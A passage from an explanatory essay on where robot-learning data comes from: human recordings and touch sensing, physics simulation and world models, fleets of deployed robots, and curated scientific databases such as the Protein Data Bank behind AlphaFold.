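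Human recordings also contain some information about touch indirectly. A person who feels a glass slipping tightens her grip, and the recording shows the tightening even though it doesn't capture the feeling. A model can copy the way people handle glasses in general, but to catch a particular glass as it starts to slip, a robot needs a signal from its own camera or sensor.

The 2026 results are evidence against Brooks's view on simple jobs, but not on hard ones. He predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. If GEN-1 does as well for its customers as in Generalist's own films, robots trained on recordings of people will be earning money folding boxes and packing phones long before that, though they may not be humanoids. None of these studies has shown a robot with the general skill of a human hand, which Brooks says the humanoid companies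 are promising. He also has a business interest, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors.

Researchers have started to record the touch data that Brooks says is missing. His example is a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person's gloved hand drives a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres away. The robot's fingers carry touch sensors, and the person feels some of the resistance at the joints. *Ego2Real* (2026) uses first-person demonstrations that include both video and touch. *Ego2Contact* (2026) tries to predict touch from ordinary first-person video. If that works beyond the laboratory, companies can add an estimate of touch to the millions of hours of video they already own. Otherwise they will have to record the delicate jobs again, with sensors on people's hands.

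## Can simulated and generated worlds supply the missing data?

Recordings of people accumulate only as fast as people work. A simulated robot doesn't have to be paid, its body can match the real robot's from the start, and thousands of copies can practise at once. Levine still counts simulation among his "sporks", his term for imperfect substitutes for real-world robot data, because a skill that works in simulation may fail in the real world.

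### How a simulator makes data

A physics simulator is a program that stores a scene as numbers, such as the position and speed of every object and joint. At each step it takes the robot's command and calculates what those numbers will be an instant later. Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of course notes, writes the step as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e)

Here x is the state of the scene, u is the command, and e stands for fixed properties such as mass. The simulator also renders what the robot's cameras would see. The images, joint positions and commands are saved together as a trajectory like the ones in DROID. The simulator can also record quantities that are hard to measure on a real robot, such as the force at each point of contact.

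In simulation, a planning program can choose the robot's movements, since it knows exactly where everything is, or the robot can learn them by reinforcement learning, starting from random movements. The robotics company Figure used reinforcement learning to teach its humanoid to walk, and said it had gathered "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours". *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) reports that the trained model then controlled the real robot without any changes. Understanding AI reports that Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and that the model could still control a four-legged robot after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. Those 1,000 years equal a hundredth of Goldberg's gap, for a single skill, and no human had to operate the robot to produce them.

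Simulated physics doesn't match real physics exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this mismatch from the loss of performance it causes, which roboticists usually call the sim-to-real gap. If a robot succeeds 95 percent of the time in simulation and 60 percent on a real table, the gap is 35 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can widen this gap, because a robot that finds an error in the simulated physics will exploit it to collect rewards.

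### Varying what nobody can measure

Developers often can't know how slippery a real floor will be. With domain randomization, they vary the friction, lighting, object weights and camera positions from one simulated attempt to the next, and hope the real conditions fall within the range.

Slides from a Stanford (2026) course describe a refinement for walking robots. A "teacher" model trains with full knowledge of the friction and terrain. A "student" then learns to copy the teacher's movements using only its own recent joint angles and motion-sensor readings. If a foot slides further than it should, those readings contain evidence that the ground is slippery, and the student learns to adjust. The simulator doesn't need to match the friction of any particular floor, as long as the training range includes it.

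Training in simulation has worked very well for some robots. Aljalbout and colleagues list four-legged robots that cross rough terrain and drones that beat human champions in races. In both cases the simulator mainly has to model the robot's own body accurately, and the robot's makers can measure that. A walking robot can also correct a bad step with the next one.

### A glass of water

Handling objects is harder to simulate. It involves changing contacts between edges and surfaces, tiny deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic roughness, as Goldberg explains in the editorial that set out his 100,000-year gap. Simulators simplify all of this to run fast. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that a simulator may treat a contact as a few points or as a spring, which can produce forces that don't exist in reality and grasps that slip.

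Suppose a robot learns in simulation to lift a glass of water that weighs 0.4 kilograms. Gravity pulls it down with 0.4 × 9.8, or 3.92 newtons. Each of the gripper's two fingers presses on the glass with a force N, and friction can hold up at most

2 × μ × N

where μ, the coefficient of friction, is higher for grippier surfaces. The simulator sets μ at 0.50. Training penalises hard squeezing, so the robot settles on 4.5 newtons per finger. That can hold 4.5 newtons, a margin of about 15 percent.

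On the real glass, condensation lowers μ to 0.42. The same squeeze can now hold only 3.78 newtons, 0.14 less than the glass's weight. The glass accelerates downwards at 0.14 ÷ 0.4, or 0.35 metres per second squared, and slides five centimetres in about half a second. It would probably slide faster than this, because friction usually drops once surfaces start to slip.

Small errors in position can also make a robot drop the glass. If the rubber fingertips push back with 5 newtons for every millimetre of compression, fingers that each stop 0.2 millimetres short press with only 3.5 newtons, and the glass falls even if the simulator had the friction right. Goldberg says that an inaccuracy of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.

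Domain randomization would help here. If μ varied between 0.3 and 0.7 in training, the robot would learn to press with at least 6.5 newtons, about 45 percent harder, and would hold the glass in every case. But a paper cup might crumple under that force. The robot would then have to notice when the cup slips and respond, which it can learn in simulation only if the simulated slip is realistic. Randomization works best when one cautious action is safe in every simulated variation.

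Nobody has a general rule for how accurate a simulator must be. In argmin's *Reticulating Splines*, a lecturer on control theory describes a self-driving result in which a crude model of the car's motion worked as well as a detailed one. He concludes that engineers have to find out by experiment.

### Grasping without any real data

*MolmoB0T* (2026) presents the best evidence that simulation alone can teach a robot to handle objects. Planning programs tried simulated grasps until one worked, and a team at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) kept 1.7 million demonstrations. Understanding AI puts the total at 5,704 hours, or less than eight months of continuous recording, from 94,200 simulated environments. The team randomized nearly everything it could, including the number and colour of the lights, and added noise to the movements so that the data would include recoveries from errors.

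The team then tested its models on real arms in four settings, with 120 attempts each, without adding any real robot data. The best model picked up and placed objects successfully in 79.2 percent of attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 succeeded in 39.2 percent, although it had been trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data and then on DROID, which uses the same arm.

Simulated data explains only part of that difference. When the team trained a copy of Physical Intelligence's older π0 design on the same simulated data, it succeeded 46.5 percent of the time. The better model's 33-point lead over this copy must come from its design or its starting point. With 120 attempts each, the difference between 46.5 and 39.2 percent could be chance. The copy clearly beat the original π0, which was trained on real data, and that is the fairest comparison of the two kinds of data. But the tests covered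 the kind of task that the simulator had produced in bulk, while π0.5 had been trained on a much wider range of tasks.

The robot did worse at opening doors. In nine attempts, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice, though hardware faults contributed to the failures. The team left out insertion, cloth, rope, food and liquids, and calls them an open challenge.

The variety of simulated scenes probably mattered more than the volume of simulated data. In Horizon Robotics' *Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, a robot trained in a single simulated scene did well there but poorly in new ones, and its success in new scenes rose as the researchers added more training scenes.

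### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Most developers have at least a little real data, so a more practical question is how much simulation can add to it. Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*. They used one simple task, in which a robot arm had to push a flat T-shaped block across a table into a marked position, using a round peg and two cameras.

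A person steering the arm supplied 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations. A planning program supplied 500 or 2,000 simulated ones. The team trained on both at once, which researchers call co-training, and minimised

L = α × L_real + (1 − α) × L_sim

The mixing ratio α is the chance that a training example comes from the real set. The team trained models with several values of α between 0 and 1 and tested each one 20 times on the real table.

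| Real demonstrations | Success with real data only | Success with the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 50 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 150 | 20 of 20 | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |

With 10 or 50 real demonstrations, every mixture beat real data alone. The mixing ratio mattered most with 10. Success fell sharply as α approached zero, so a few real examples helped a great deal, even though 10 among 2,000 is only half a percent.

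To find out where the gain levels off, the team replaced the real table with a second, more realistic simulator, where each model could make 200 attempts. As the team raised the number of ordinary simulated demonstrations to 4,000, success climbed and then flattened. Only more demonstrations from the second simulator raised the level at which it flattened.

The team also fitted a curve to the error in the predicted movements, where S is the number of simulated demonstrations and T the number from the target world:

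error ∝ S^(−0.285) × T^(−0.587)

Doubling the simulated data cuts the error by 18 percent, and doubling the target data cuts it by 33 percent. A developer would therefore have to increase the simulated data about 4.2-fold to match one doubling of target data. That is worthwhile when a planning program can generate 25,000 demonstrations without human help, as it did here. But the error seemed to flatten slightly at the largest amounts, so the multiple needed probably rises.

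Wei and colleagues found that a simulator's physics mattered more than its appearance. Accurate physics raised success by 15.5 percent. Perfectly realistic images lowered it slightly, because the model could no longer distinguish simulation from reality, and the two required different movements. Adding a label that identified the world eliminated this decline.

Levine fears that stronger models will keep substitute data separate and learn less from it. The best models here did distinguish simulated data from real data, but simulation still helped them. They relied mostly on real demonstrations and used simulated ones in situations the real ones didn't cover. Once the simulated data covered those situations, adding more helped little, which would explain the plateau.

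The need for real data seems to conflict with the results of *MolmoB0T*, whose robots were trained without any. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. Pushing a block depends on sliding friction throughout, while small errors matter less when a robot has a firm grasp on a solid object. Wei and colleagues expected inaccurate simulated physics to cause fewer problems in tasks with a secure grasp.

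### Vedder's last research agenda

In Vedder's plan, simulation comes after robots have learned the basics from recordings. He expects robots, like language models, to then be trained with reinforcement learning, which now takes most of the computing power used in language-model training.

Vedder's reason is reliability. A model that only imitates learns to produce a plausible next step, even when it doesn't know what to do. It can also mistake something that accompanies a good result for the cause of that result. Roboticists usually fix such errors by having a person take over when the robot goes wrong and adding the correction to the training data. Vedder thinks they can't do that for every new task. Reinforcement learning scores the whole attempt, so a robot that heads confidently in the wrong direction and never recovers gets a low score.

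Rare failures also take a long time to find on hardware. If a robot fails once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt takes a minute, finding one failure takes about 17 hours. A simulator running 4,000 copies of the robot at normal speed would produce about four failures a minute.

The practice would follow an approach Vedder calls "Real to (Traditional) Sim to Real". Developers record a real scene, rebuild it in a conventional physics simulator, let the robot practise there, and then return the robot to the real scene. Vedder says he is highly confident in this approach.

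Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment that supports starting with imitation. Researchers tried to teach a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail by reinforcement learning. When they rewarded only complete success, the hand learned nothing because it never succeeded. When they rewarded steps such as touching and lifting the hammer, it learned the task in 50 hours, but with an awkward grip that probably wouldn't work in reality. Adding 25 human demonstrations cut the time to about six hours and improved the technique.

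Vedder also cites GPT-6 Astra, which he describes as the first publicly released vision-language model pretrained on both first-person video and teleoperation. He credits that training for its basic robot skills. If he is right, Astra is weaker evidence that text can teach a robot to move.

The analogy with language is weakest when it comes to the simulator. A program can check the answer to a sum exactly, but a simulated kitchen is only as accurate as the measurements used to build it. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, developers have to recover every object's shape, appearance, weight and friction from the recordings, as well as how its parts move. Software can now reconstruct shape and appearance fairly well, but its guesses about moving parts still differ considerably from reality.

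### Early results from rebuilt scenes

World Labs, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, bought the simulation start-up SceniX in July 2026. A week later, it published *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), in which robots trained entirely in rebuilt simulations routed a power cord around a refrigerator, plugged in cables, moved test tubes and picked single pencils out of a pile. Each robot worked for an hour without help.

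Cables bend and rub, so this result goes beyond the rigid objects of *MolmoB0T*. But the company, which wants to sell the system, doesn't say how many attempts each hour-long run contained. The phrase "zero real-world training data" also needs qualifying, because the company uses real demonstrations of a task when it rebuilds the scene.

Rebuilt scenes may already be good enough for comparing models. World Labs gave each version of its cube-passing models 2,000 simulated attempts and 100 real ones, and the versions that did better in simulation also did better in reality. *SimFoundry*, an Nvidia project that builds such scenes automatically, reports a correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real success across seven tasks and five model designs. Even with a high correlation, simulated success rates can be far from the real ones. In one example on the project's page, a model called DreamZero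 succeeded 28 percent of the time in simulation and 16 percent in reality. So a developer could use the simulator to choose between models, but not to decide when one is ready for a customer.

Vedder's plan requires more of the simulator than this. A model that practises in simulation for millions of attempts can find and exploit errors in the simulated physics, an opportunity that a model that learned by imitation doesn't have. A model could therefore learn bad habits even in a simulator that ranks models correctly.

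### Simulators that learn from video

Soft objects are hard to describe with equations, as *WorldGym* (2025) explains. A world model instead learns from recordings how a scene changes from one moment to the next. Given a camera image and a movement, it generates video of what would happen.

According to The Decoder's *Nvidia's DreamDojo is an open source world model for robot training*, Nvidia pretrained DreamDojo on 44,000 hours of first-person human video. Ordinary video doesn't record movement commands, so the software inferred a substitute from the changes between frames. Nvidia then trained the model further on recordings from a particular robot. The model runs at 10 frames a second and stays stable for more than a minute, so a person can steer a robot inside the generated scene.

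A generated scene is useful for practice only if it responds correctly to the robot. If the gripper misses the cup but the video shows the cup rising anyway, the robot learns that a missed grasp succeeds. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a test in which two groups of robots started with the same skills and practised in different world models, with the same amount of data and training. On four real tasks, the group whose world model followed commands more faithfully had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher. Each success rate comes from 25 attempts, so the smallest lead is only three successes.

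In *WorldSample* (2026), a real robot practises by reinforcement learning, and a world model generates additional experience from what the robot has just done. This method averaged 82 percent success across five real tasks, compared with 56 percent for HIL-SERL, which learned without generated video, and 64 and 69 percent for two other methods that used world models. On the hardest task, WorldSample succeeded 42 percent of the time and HIL-SERL 10 percent.

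Other developers turn the video predictor into the robot's controller. The model learns from ordinary video how scenes change, then learns from a smaller set of robot recordings which movements produce the changes it predicts. Runway, a company known for video generation, released one such model, Praxis-1, in September 2026. In an essay for a newsletter that Runway sponsors, the company's co-chief executive argues that robot data is limited and video "practically infinite" (Germanidis, in *Runway*). Chen (2025) argues in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Video as the Language of Embodied Intelligence*, that words are too limited a way to describe movement. Chen calls his video model for planning robot motion "preliminary yet promising".

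### Does generated video contain anything new?

A theorem in information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit. If a generator learns only from a set of recordings, its videos can't contain more information about the world than the recordings did:

I(world; generated video) ≤ I(world; recordings)

A generator whose training data never shows a wet glass slipping has no way to learn how easily wet glasses slip. Even a million generated videos of wet glasses would all reflect the same untested estimate.

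Generated video can still help because the generator may have learned from recordings that the robot hasn't. DreamDojo's 44,000 hours of human video contain much that a robot's own short training set leaves out, and the robot can learn some of it by practicing in generated video.

The other reason is that a learner rarely extracts everything its data contains. The rules of Go fit on a page, and Google DeepMind's program became better than any human by playing against itself. Its games added no information beyond the rules, but playing them let the program learn the rules' consequences. *WorldSample* likewise attributes its gains to getting more out of each real attempt.

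A world model's rules, however, are approximate, unlike Go's. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) claims that its model handles movements it never saw in training, and that the model has learned how commands move the arm instead of memorising examples. The paper's evidence on that point is a set of sample videos, which may show that the arm goes where it should but can't establish that a simulated cup would slip when a real one would.

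A hand-written physics simulator, by contrast, adds information where its equations are good, as for a falling drone or a rigid box, because those equations come from centuries of physics and not from robot recordings. The equations for cloth and wet glass are poor, so both kinds of simulator need more real measurements there.

### What would change their minds

Generalist wants robots that can do whole categories of unfamiliar tasks quickly and reliably with no data for the specific task. Short of that, it says robots would be commercially viable if they succeeded more than 99 percent of the time across a broad range of tasks, with about an hour of robot data for each. GEN-1 has reached that level on a few tasks. The company expects to make the remaining progress with recordings of physical work. But it has also spent more than a year combining ideas from world models with its own methods,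 so it would have little trouble adopting a simulator that worked.

For Vedder, the decisive result would be a robot that learned a job by imitation, practised it only in a simulated reconstruction of the scene, and then did it more reliably in the real world than a robot that people had corrected by hand. If robots keep learning behaviours in simulation that fail on the real table, his agenda fails even if the imitation stage goes well.

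Goldberg calls physically accurate simulation of manipulation a Grand Challenge, and says researchers agree. Most of the experts that Understanding AI interviewed were also doubtful about simulation, though Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Ai2 project, and Skild's Deepak Pathak were not. The 79 percent result on solid objects is mostly compatible with the doubters' view. They would have to reconsider if robots trained in simulation could push pegs into tight holes, fold laundry and handle food as reliably as robots trained on real recordings.

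World Labs' work with cables and test tubes is the closest anyone has come, and outsiders could easily check it by counting successes. Showing that a robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 300 attempts without a failure. The 100 real-world attempts that World Labs gave each version of its cube-passing models would be too few, because a robot that succeeds 97 percent of the time would complete 100 attempts without a failure about one time in 20.

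## Can robots at work collect their own training data?

A robot doing paid work records its own joints under real friction, which avoids the main faults of video and simulation data. The customer pays for the robot's hours, so the data is a by-product, as web text was. Wulfmeier makes the same comparison in *A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence*, on behalf of Nomagic, a warehouse-robot company where he is chief scientist.

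### How the loop works

Suppose a company rents a shirt-folding robot to a laundromat. The deployment loop, which roboticists often call a data flywheel, runs like this:

1. The company trains the robot until it folds well enough for the laundromat to pay for it, with a person on call for the shirts it can't manage.
2. While the robot works, a computer saves the camera images and joint movements from every fold.
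3. A person or a sensor marks each fold as a success or a failure. If a person takes over, the computer saves the correction too.
4. The company retrains its model on these recordings and sends the new version to all its robots.
5. The robots now need less help, so the company can rent out more of them and give them harder jobs, which produce new kinds of recordings.

Goldberg and Levine both expect this loop to work, but they disagree about how to get the first robot hired.

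### Starting with conventional engineering

Goldberg would use what he calls Good Old-Fashioned Engineering. Engineers divide the robot's software into modules that they can test and repair separately, such as one that plans the arm's path and another that filters noise out of the sensor readings. Learned models work alongside these modules. Goldberg has been told that Waymo's robot taxis combine the two this way, and he knows that the parcel-sorting machines of his company, Ambi Robotics, do.

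Ambi trained its first robots in simulation and then deployed more than 80 machines with parcel shippers across the United States. In four years they sorted over 100 million packages, which produced the 22 data-years that Goldberg cites. The robots sorted about 500 packages per recorded hour.

In January 2025, *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, described a model pretrained on 20 million images from the machines, about a tenth of what Ambi had. In pretraining, the model learned to reconstruct one camera's view from another's. After further training, its depth estimates had 19 percent less error than those of Ambi's previous model, and its predictions of whether a grasp would succeed had 16 percent less. Pretraining on public image collections instead made the depth error 23 percent higher, though those collections were probably smaller as well as less relevant. Ambi measured all this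 on stored images, so the figures don't show how many fewer packages the machines dropped.

Conventional software can also protect customers from a model that isn't ready. Wulfmeier says current models, used alone, succeed far less often than customers require. Nomagic's older software catches the model's failures, so the company can run the model at a paying customer's site while the model is still improving. He thinks the final gains needed to reach 99.9 percent reliability have to come from running at such sites, because the rarest problems appear only there.

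### Starting with a general model

Levine would start with a general model and give it larger jobs as it improves. He told Patel that coding assistants developed this way, from completing a few lines to writing most of a simple code change. A robot might likewise begin by making coffee and end up running the coffee shop. He also thinks household work suits learning from experience better than driving does. A robot that breaks a dish can clean up and do better next time, whereas a car's mistakes are too dangerous to learn from this way.

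His company's main evidence is *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), in which robots practise by reinforcement learning. The robot attempts a job, a person marks the attempt as a success or failure, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second model then learns to estimate how many time steps remain until the job is done.

Suppose this second model estimates that a shirt needs another 100 steps. Ten steps later, a robot making normal progress would have 90 left. If the new estimate is 80, the robot's movements saved 10 steps. If the robot has dropped a sleeve and the estimate is 130, they added 40. The training program labels movements that did well enough "positive" and the rest "negative", and always labels human corrections positive. The robot's model trains on all of them with the labels attached, and at work it receives the "positive" label as an instruction,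 so it can learn from failures without copying them.

The robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts without human corrections, in two rounds of 300 attempts each. The first round raised the success rate to over 90 percent, and the two rounds together raised garments folded per hour by half. Attempts were limited to 200 seconds, so a round produced at most 17 hours of recordings. Box assembly needed more practice, and output fell after the first round before doubling after the second. Successful jobs per hour more than doubled for espresso and a more varied mix of laundry, and failures fell by about half.

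Robots can also become faster than the people who demonstrate the task. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot practised plugging in an Ethernet cable while a small added network learned to adjust the main model's movements. The median attempt shortened from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for human operators, and half of the robot's attempts were faster than any human demonstration. The robot needed 15 minutes of recordings, which took two hours to collect, mostly because of resets and other overhead.

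Robots can pool their practice data. In *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 of AgiBot's two-armed robots practiced eight tasks, including brewing tea and restocking groceries. One shared model reached an average success rate of 95 percent, typically after a few hours of practice.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a run with 96 robots. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. The model then trains more often on what the robots did in those moments. The success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent, or from about 25 failures to 2 in 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no data. The starting model had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections, so the fleet's practice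 replaced only the last part of the human teaching.

In both *π*0.6* and *Learning from Fleet Experience*, people still marked each attempt and reset the scene. According to a survey, *Physical AI* (2026), deployment loops have worked best where robots can easily detect success. Early projects concentrated on grasping because a robot can sense whether it is holding something. A robot has more trouble judging whether a shirt is folded neatly, but a person can mark a fold in much less time than it takes to steer the robot through it.

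### How many hours a fleet would record

A robot working 16 hours a day, every day, records 5,840 hours a year. The table compares the hours that fleets of such robots would record with the 877 million hours in Goldberg's gap.

| Robots | Hours recorded per year | Years to reach 877 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.8 million | 150 |
| 10,000 | 58 million | 15 |
| 100,000 | 584 million | 1.5 |

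Even the smallest fleet would match Generalist AI's half a million hours in about a month. It would take less than two years to reach the 10 million hours that Goldman Sachs suggested.

Real machines may record far less. In February 2026, Ambi Robotics (2026) reported a total of more than 250,000 hours, up from more than 200,000 in January 2025. If both figures are close to the true totals, 80 machines recorded about 50,000 hours in a year, or less than two hours a day each. At that rate, every figure in the last column of the table would be about ten times higher, and 100,000 robots would need 15 years. Ambi may count only the time spent moving packages, or the machines may stand idle until the evening's parcels arrive.

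Enough robots already exist that the number of machines is a minor problem. The Polish technology site Chip.pl reports that Amazon has more than a million in its warehouses. At 16 hours a day, together they would work more than 877 million hours in about two months. But Amazon doesn't claim to have trained a single model on their combined data. It has helped build tools with Nvidia that other companies can use to train robots in simulation, put them to work and retrain them on the most interesting cases.

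### Many hours of the same job

Levine told Heater that some very repetitive tasks may teach a model little after the first few hours, but the error of Ambi's model was still falling after 20,000 hours of parcel data. Ambi's model probably kept improving because it judges depth and grip, and the images keep showing new boxes and bags. The same images would do much less for a model that has to learn new movements, since the machine makes almost the same movement every time.

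Levine prefers jobs that a robot does fairly well but still gets wrong in ways it can fix. The robot learns less from such a job as it improves. A robot that handles 100 items an hour and succeeds 90 percent of the time makes ten mistakes an hour. At 99.9 percent it makes one every ten hours, so a company needs 100 times as many working hours to record the same number of mistakes. A growing fleet could supply those hours, but only if customers want that many robots for the job.

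Companies also need their customers' permission to train on the data. A folding robot in a home films the home, and a warehouse owner may not want its recordings to improve a competitor's robots. But two robot companies, Weave and Ultra, have let Physical Intelligence train on data from their machines. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence opened a test service that lets other companies upload robot data and adapt its models. These uploads improve the shared model only if the companies also agree to that use.

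### Why chatbots haven't done this already

Millions of people use language assistants, and Patel asked Levine why the assistants haven't learned every job in the economy from that use. Levine conceded that they don't learn from use automatically. Developers study what an assistant does and adjust its training themselves. He said the hard part is getting a reliable signal of what the assistant should have done, though he thinks an automatic version is close.

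He sees no deep reason why robots should be different, but some practical ones. People can see when a shirt is badly folded, but may never find out that a chatbot's answer was wrong. A person working beside the robot also has a reason to help, because they want the job to succeed. This advantage is plausible for visible mistakes in supervised work, but smaller when the robot works alone or makes a mistake that shows up later, such as overtightening a screw that fails after a month.

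### What was at work by late 2026

In May 2026, Levine told Heater that his own company's deployments were experiments. One robot folded boxes for a chocolate maker across the street from the office, and another made coffee for staff who ordered it by message. Sacra's company profile *Physical Intelligence* says the firm reportedly still had no revenue in October. Heater guessed that most trials of humanoid robots involved fewer than ten machines. AgiBot had a manufacturing trial of its reinforcement-learning system with Longcheer Technology, according to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025).

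Weave and Ultra had robots doing paid work using Physical Intelligence's models. Weave, which had 15 employees, told Heater it had more robots than staff. Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses around San Francisco, and remote workers step in when a fold goes wrong. Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses, and one worked a full shift with people controlling it less than 4 percent of the time.

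Both companies compared versions of the same model pretrained with and without their own data, and Physical Intelligence (2026) published the results. With Weave's data, the robots had 42 percent fewer episodes of repeated missed grasps per load of laundry and needed half as many interventions. With Ultra's data, its robots packed more items an hour. Both gains were in jobs the robots were already doing. This is the best evidence that recordings from paid work improve a robot, although the two companies supplied the figures and have an interest in the partnership.

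No operator appears to have shown that such recordings improved performance on a different job. Ambi says it is building its package-stacking machine on the model it trained on sorting. Goldberg calls stacking very different from sorting, but neither he nor the company gives figures for how much the sorting data helped. Nomagic intends to test whether its data carries over to a new gripper for shoeboxes, but that would be a different tool for similar work. Wang and colleagues' shared model improved on eight tasks, but the robots had practised those tasks.

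In the abstract of *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (November 2025), Goldberg wrote that Ambi's recordings close the gap for "a practical subclass of robot skills". This claim is narrower than his talk of a flywheel suggests.

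## Do curated scientific databases play the part of the web?

Some sciences already had large datasets when modern AI arrived, because researchers had spent decades recording and sharing measurements for other purposes. If models can learn from these databases much as language models learned from web text, language wasn't the only field with abundant data already available for training. Proteins and weather are the strongest cases. For materials and living cells, developers have had to build much of the training data themselves, and the results are more mixed.

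### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can get the letters cheaply by sequencing DNA, but working out a single structure in the laboratory may take months or years.

Crystallographers founded the Protein Data Bank in 1971 to share the structures they had worked out. It opened with seven structures, at a time when scientists mailed each other boxes of punched cards (*The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource*). By April 2026 it held 251,806 (RCSB PDB, 2026). About 60,000 scientists contributed them (*RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*).

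Depositing structures was voluntary at first. In the 1980s the biochemist Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned to make it a condition of publication, and a committee of crystallographers published guidelines in 1989. Most journals now require scientists to deposit a new structure's coordinates and the experimental data behind them before publication, according to the article *Protein Data Bank*. Many funders require it too.

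The experiments were expensive. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a page on the archive's economic value, puts the cost of replacing the whole archive above $20 billion, assuming an average of $100,000 to repeat each experiment. A newer RCSB PDB leaflet gives more than $23 billion. The organisation has an interest in a high figure, but even a tenth of either estimate would be over $2 billion. Running the archive costs far less, about $5 million a year according to *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments*. Governments and charities paid for most of the experiments through research grants.

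Each structure also contains far more data than the single number a metallurgist gets from an alloy. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 amino acid pairs, and the structure gives the distance between the two in each pair. These distances aren't independent, since about 900 coordinates determine them all, but 900 coordinates are still a lot to learn from one example.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting structures from letters, combined the costly structures with the cheap sequences. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of different proteins with known structures at about 100,000. The two largest sequence databases that the model drew on hold 2.4 billion and 1.2 billion entries, according to *Clustering the protein universe of life using DIAMOND DeepClust*. Even allowing for overlap, that is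 tens of thousands of sequences for every solved protein. The method works like this:

1. Software searches the databases for relatives of the protein, such as the versions found in other species, and lines up their letters in rows.
2. The network looks for positions that change together. If one position switches from a positive to a negative charge whenever another does the reverse, the two probably touch in the folded protein.
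3. The network outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens. In training, the program compares these positions with the structure in the Protein Data Bank.
4. The trained network predicts structures for about 350,000 sequences that lack one. The team keeps the confident predictions and trains a fresh network on these and the real structures together.

The team also hid some letters in the lined-up sequences and trained the network to predict them, much as language models train on text. They designed the network to favor predictions that obey geometric limits. For instance, two amino acids that are each within 5 units of a third can't be more than 10 units apart. Jumper and colleagues found that the structures alone were enough for high accuracy, and that the fourth step improved it considerably. By the end, predicted structures made up 75 percent of the training mix, according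 to *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research*.

Protein researchers also had an agreed test. In the CASP competition, held every two years, teams predict structures that laboratories have recently solved but not yet made public, so nobody can train on the answers. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best method's was 2.8 ångströms. On structures deposited after the team had fixed its training data, AlphaFold 2's median error was 1.46 ångströms.

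Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "depended critically on open access" to the archive's structures. They work for the archive, but the training data supports their claim. AlphaFold 3, like its predecessor, used only public data, including a copy of the Protein Data Bank downloaded in January 2023, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*.

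### Do more sequences still help?

Sequence databases keep growing, so protein models can test whether more cheap data keeps improving performance. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 models of the same design, each trained on the sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. These models learn to predict the letters in a protein sequence, as a language model does with text, and are not trained on structures or laboratory results.

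The team then tested how well each model could predict a mutation's effect on a protein. The test used 213 sets of laboratory experiments in which other researchers had changed a protein's letters and measured how well it still worked. A model's prediction was the probability it gave to the changed sequence. The team correlated each model's ranking of the changed sequences with the measured ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

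Accuracy rose and fell from year to year, peaking at only 0.38. It dropped between 2018 and 2021, although the database had gained about a billion sequences. One reason may be that the newer sequences increasingly resembled ones already there. Web crawls are full of repetition too, but by Vedder's account, nearly every new page still added something once developers had removed the duplicates.

Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models haven't reached saturation, because their accuracy still depends on which sequences the database contains. That interpretation is generous, since each model was small and trained only once. Some of the ups and downs in accuracy may be chance, and a flat trend with noise would look much the same. The results do show that adding sequences in bulk isn't a reliable way to improve predictions of function.

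Laboratory measurements helped much more. When the team fitted a simple formula to the models' outputs using 10 percent of the measurements, the correlation rose to 0.52, and with 80 percent it reached about 0.675. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data. A simple encoding of which amino acid was at each position did better than the models' outputs until many measurements were available, but the encoding's performance fell almost to zero when no position appeared in both sets. Even then, adding measurements consistently improved the predictions, whereas training on a later year's sequences didn't.

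For one much-studied bacterial protein, beta-lactamase, extra sequences did help. The correlation rose from about 0.25 for early models to more than 0.6 for later ones. A model fitted to a single past experiment also reached about 0.6, matching the sequence-only models of around 2020. But the experiments on this protein had tested nearly the same mutations, so the fitted model's training data already included most of the mutations it was tested on.

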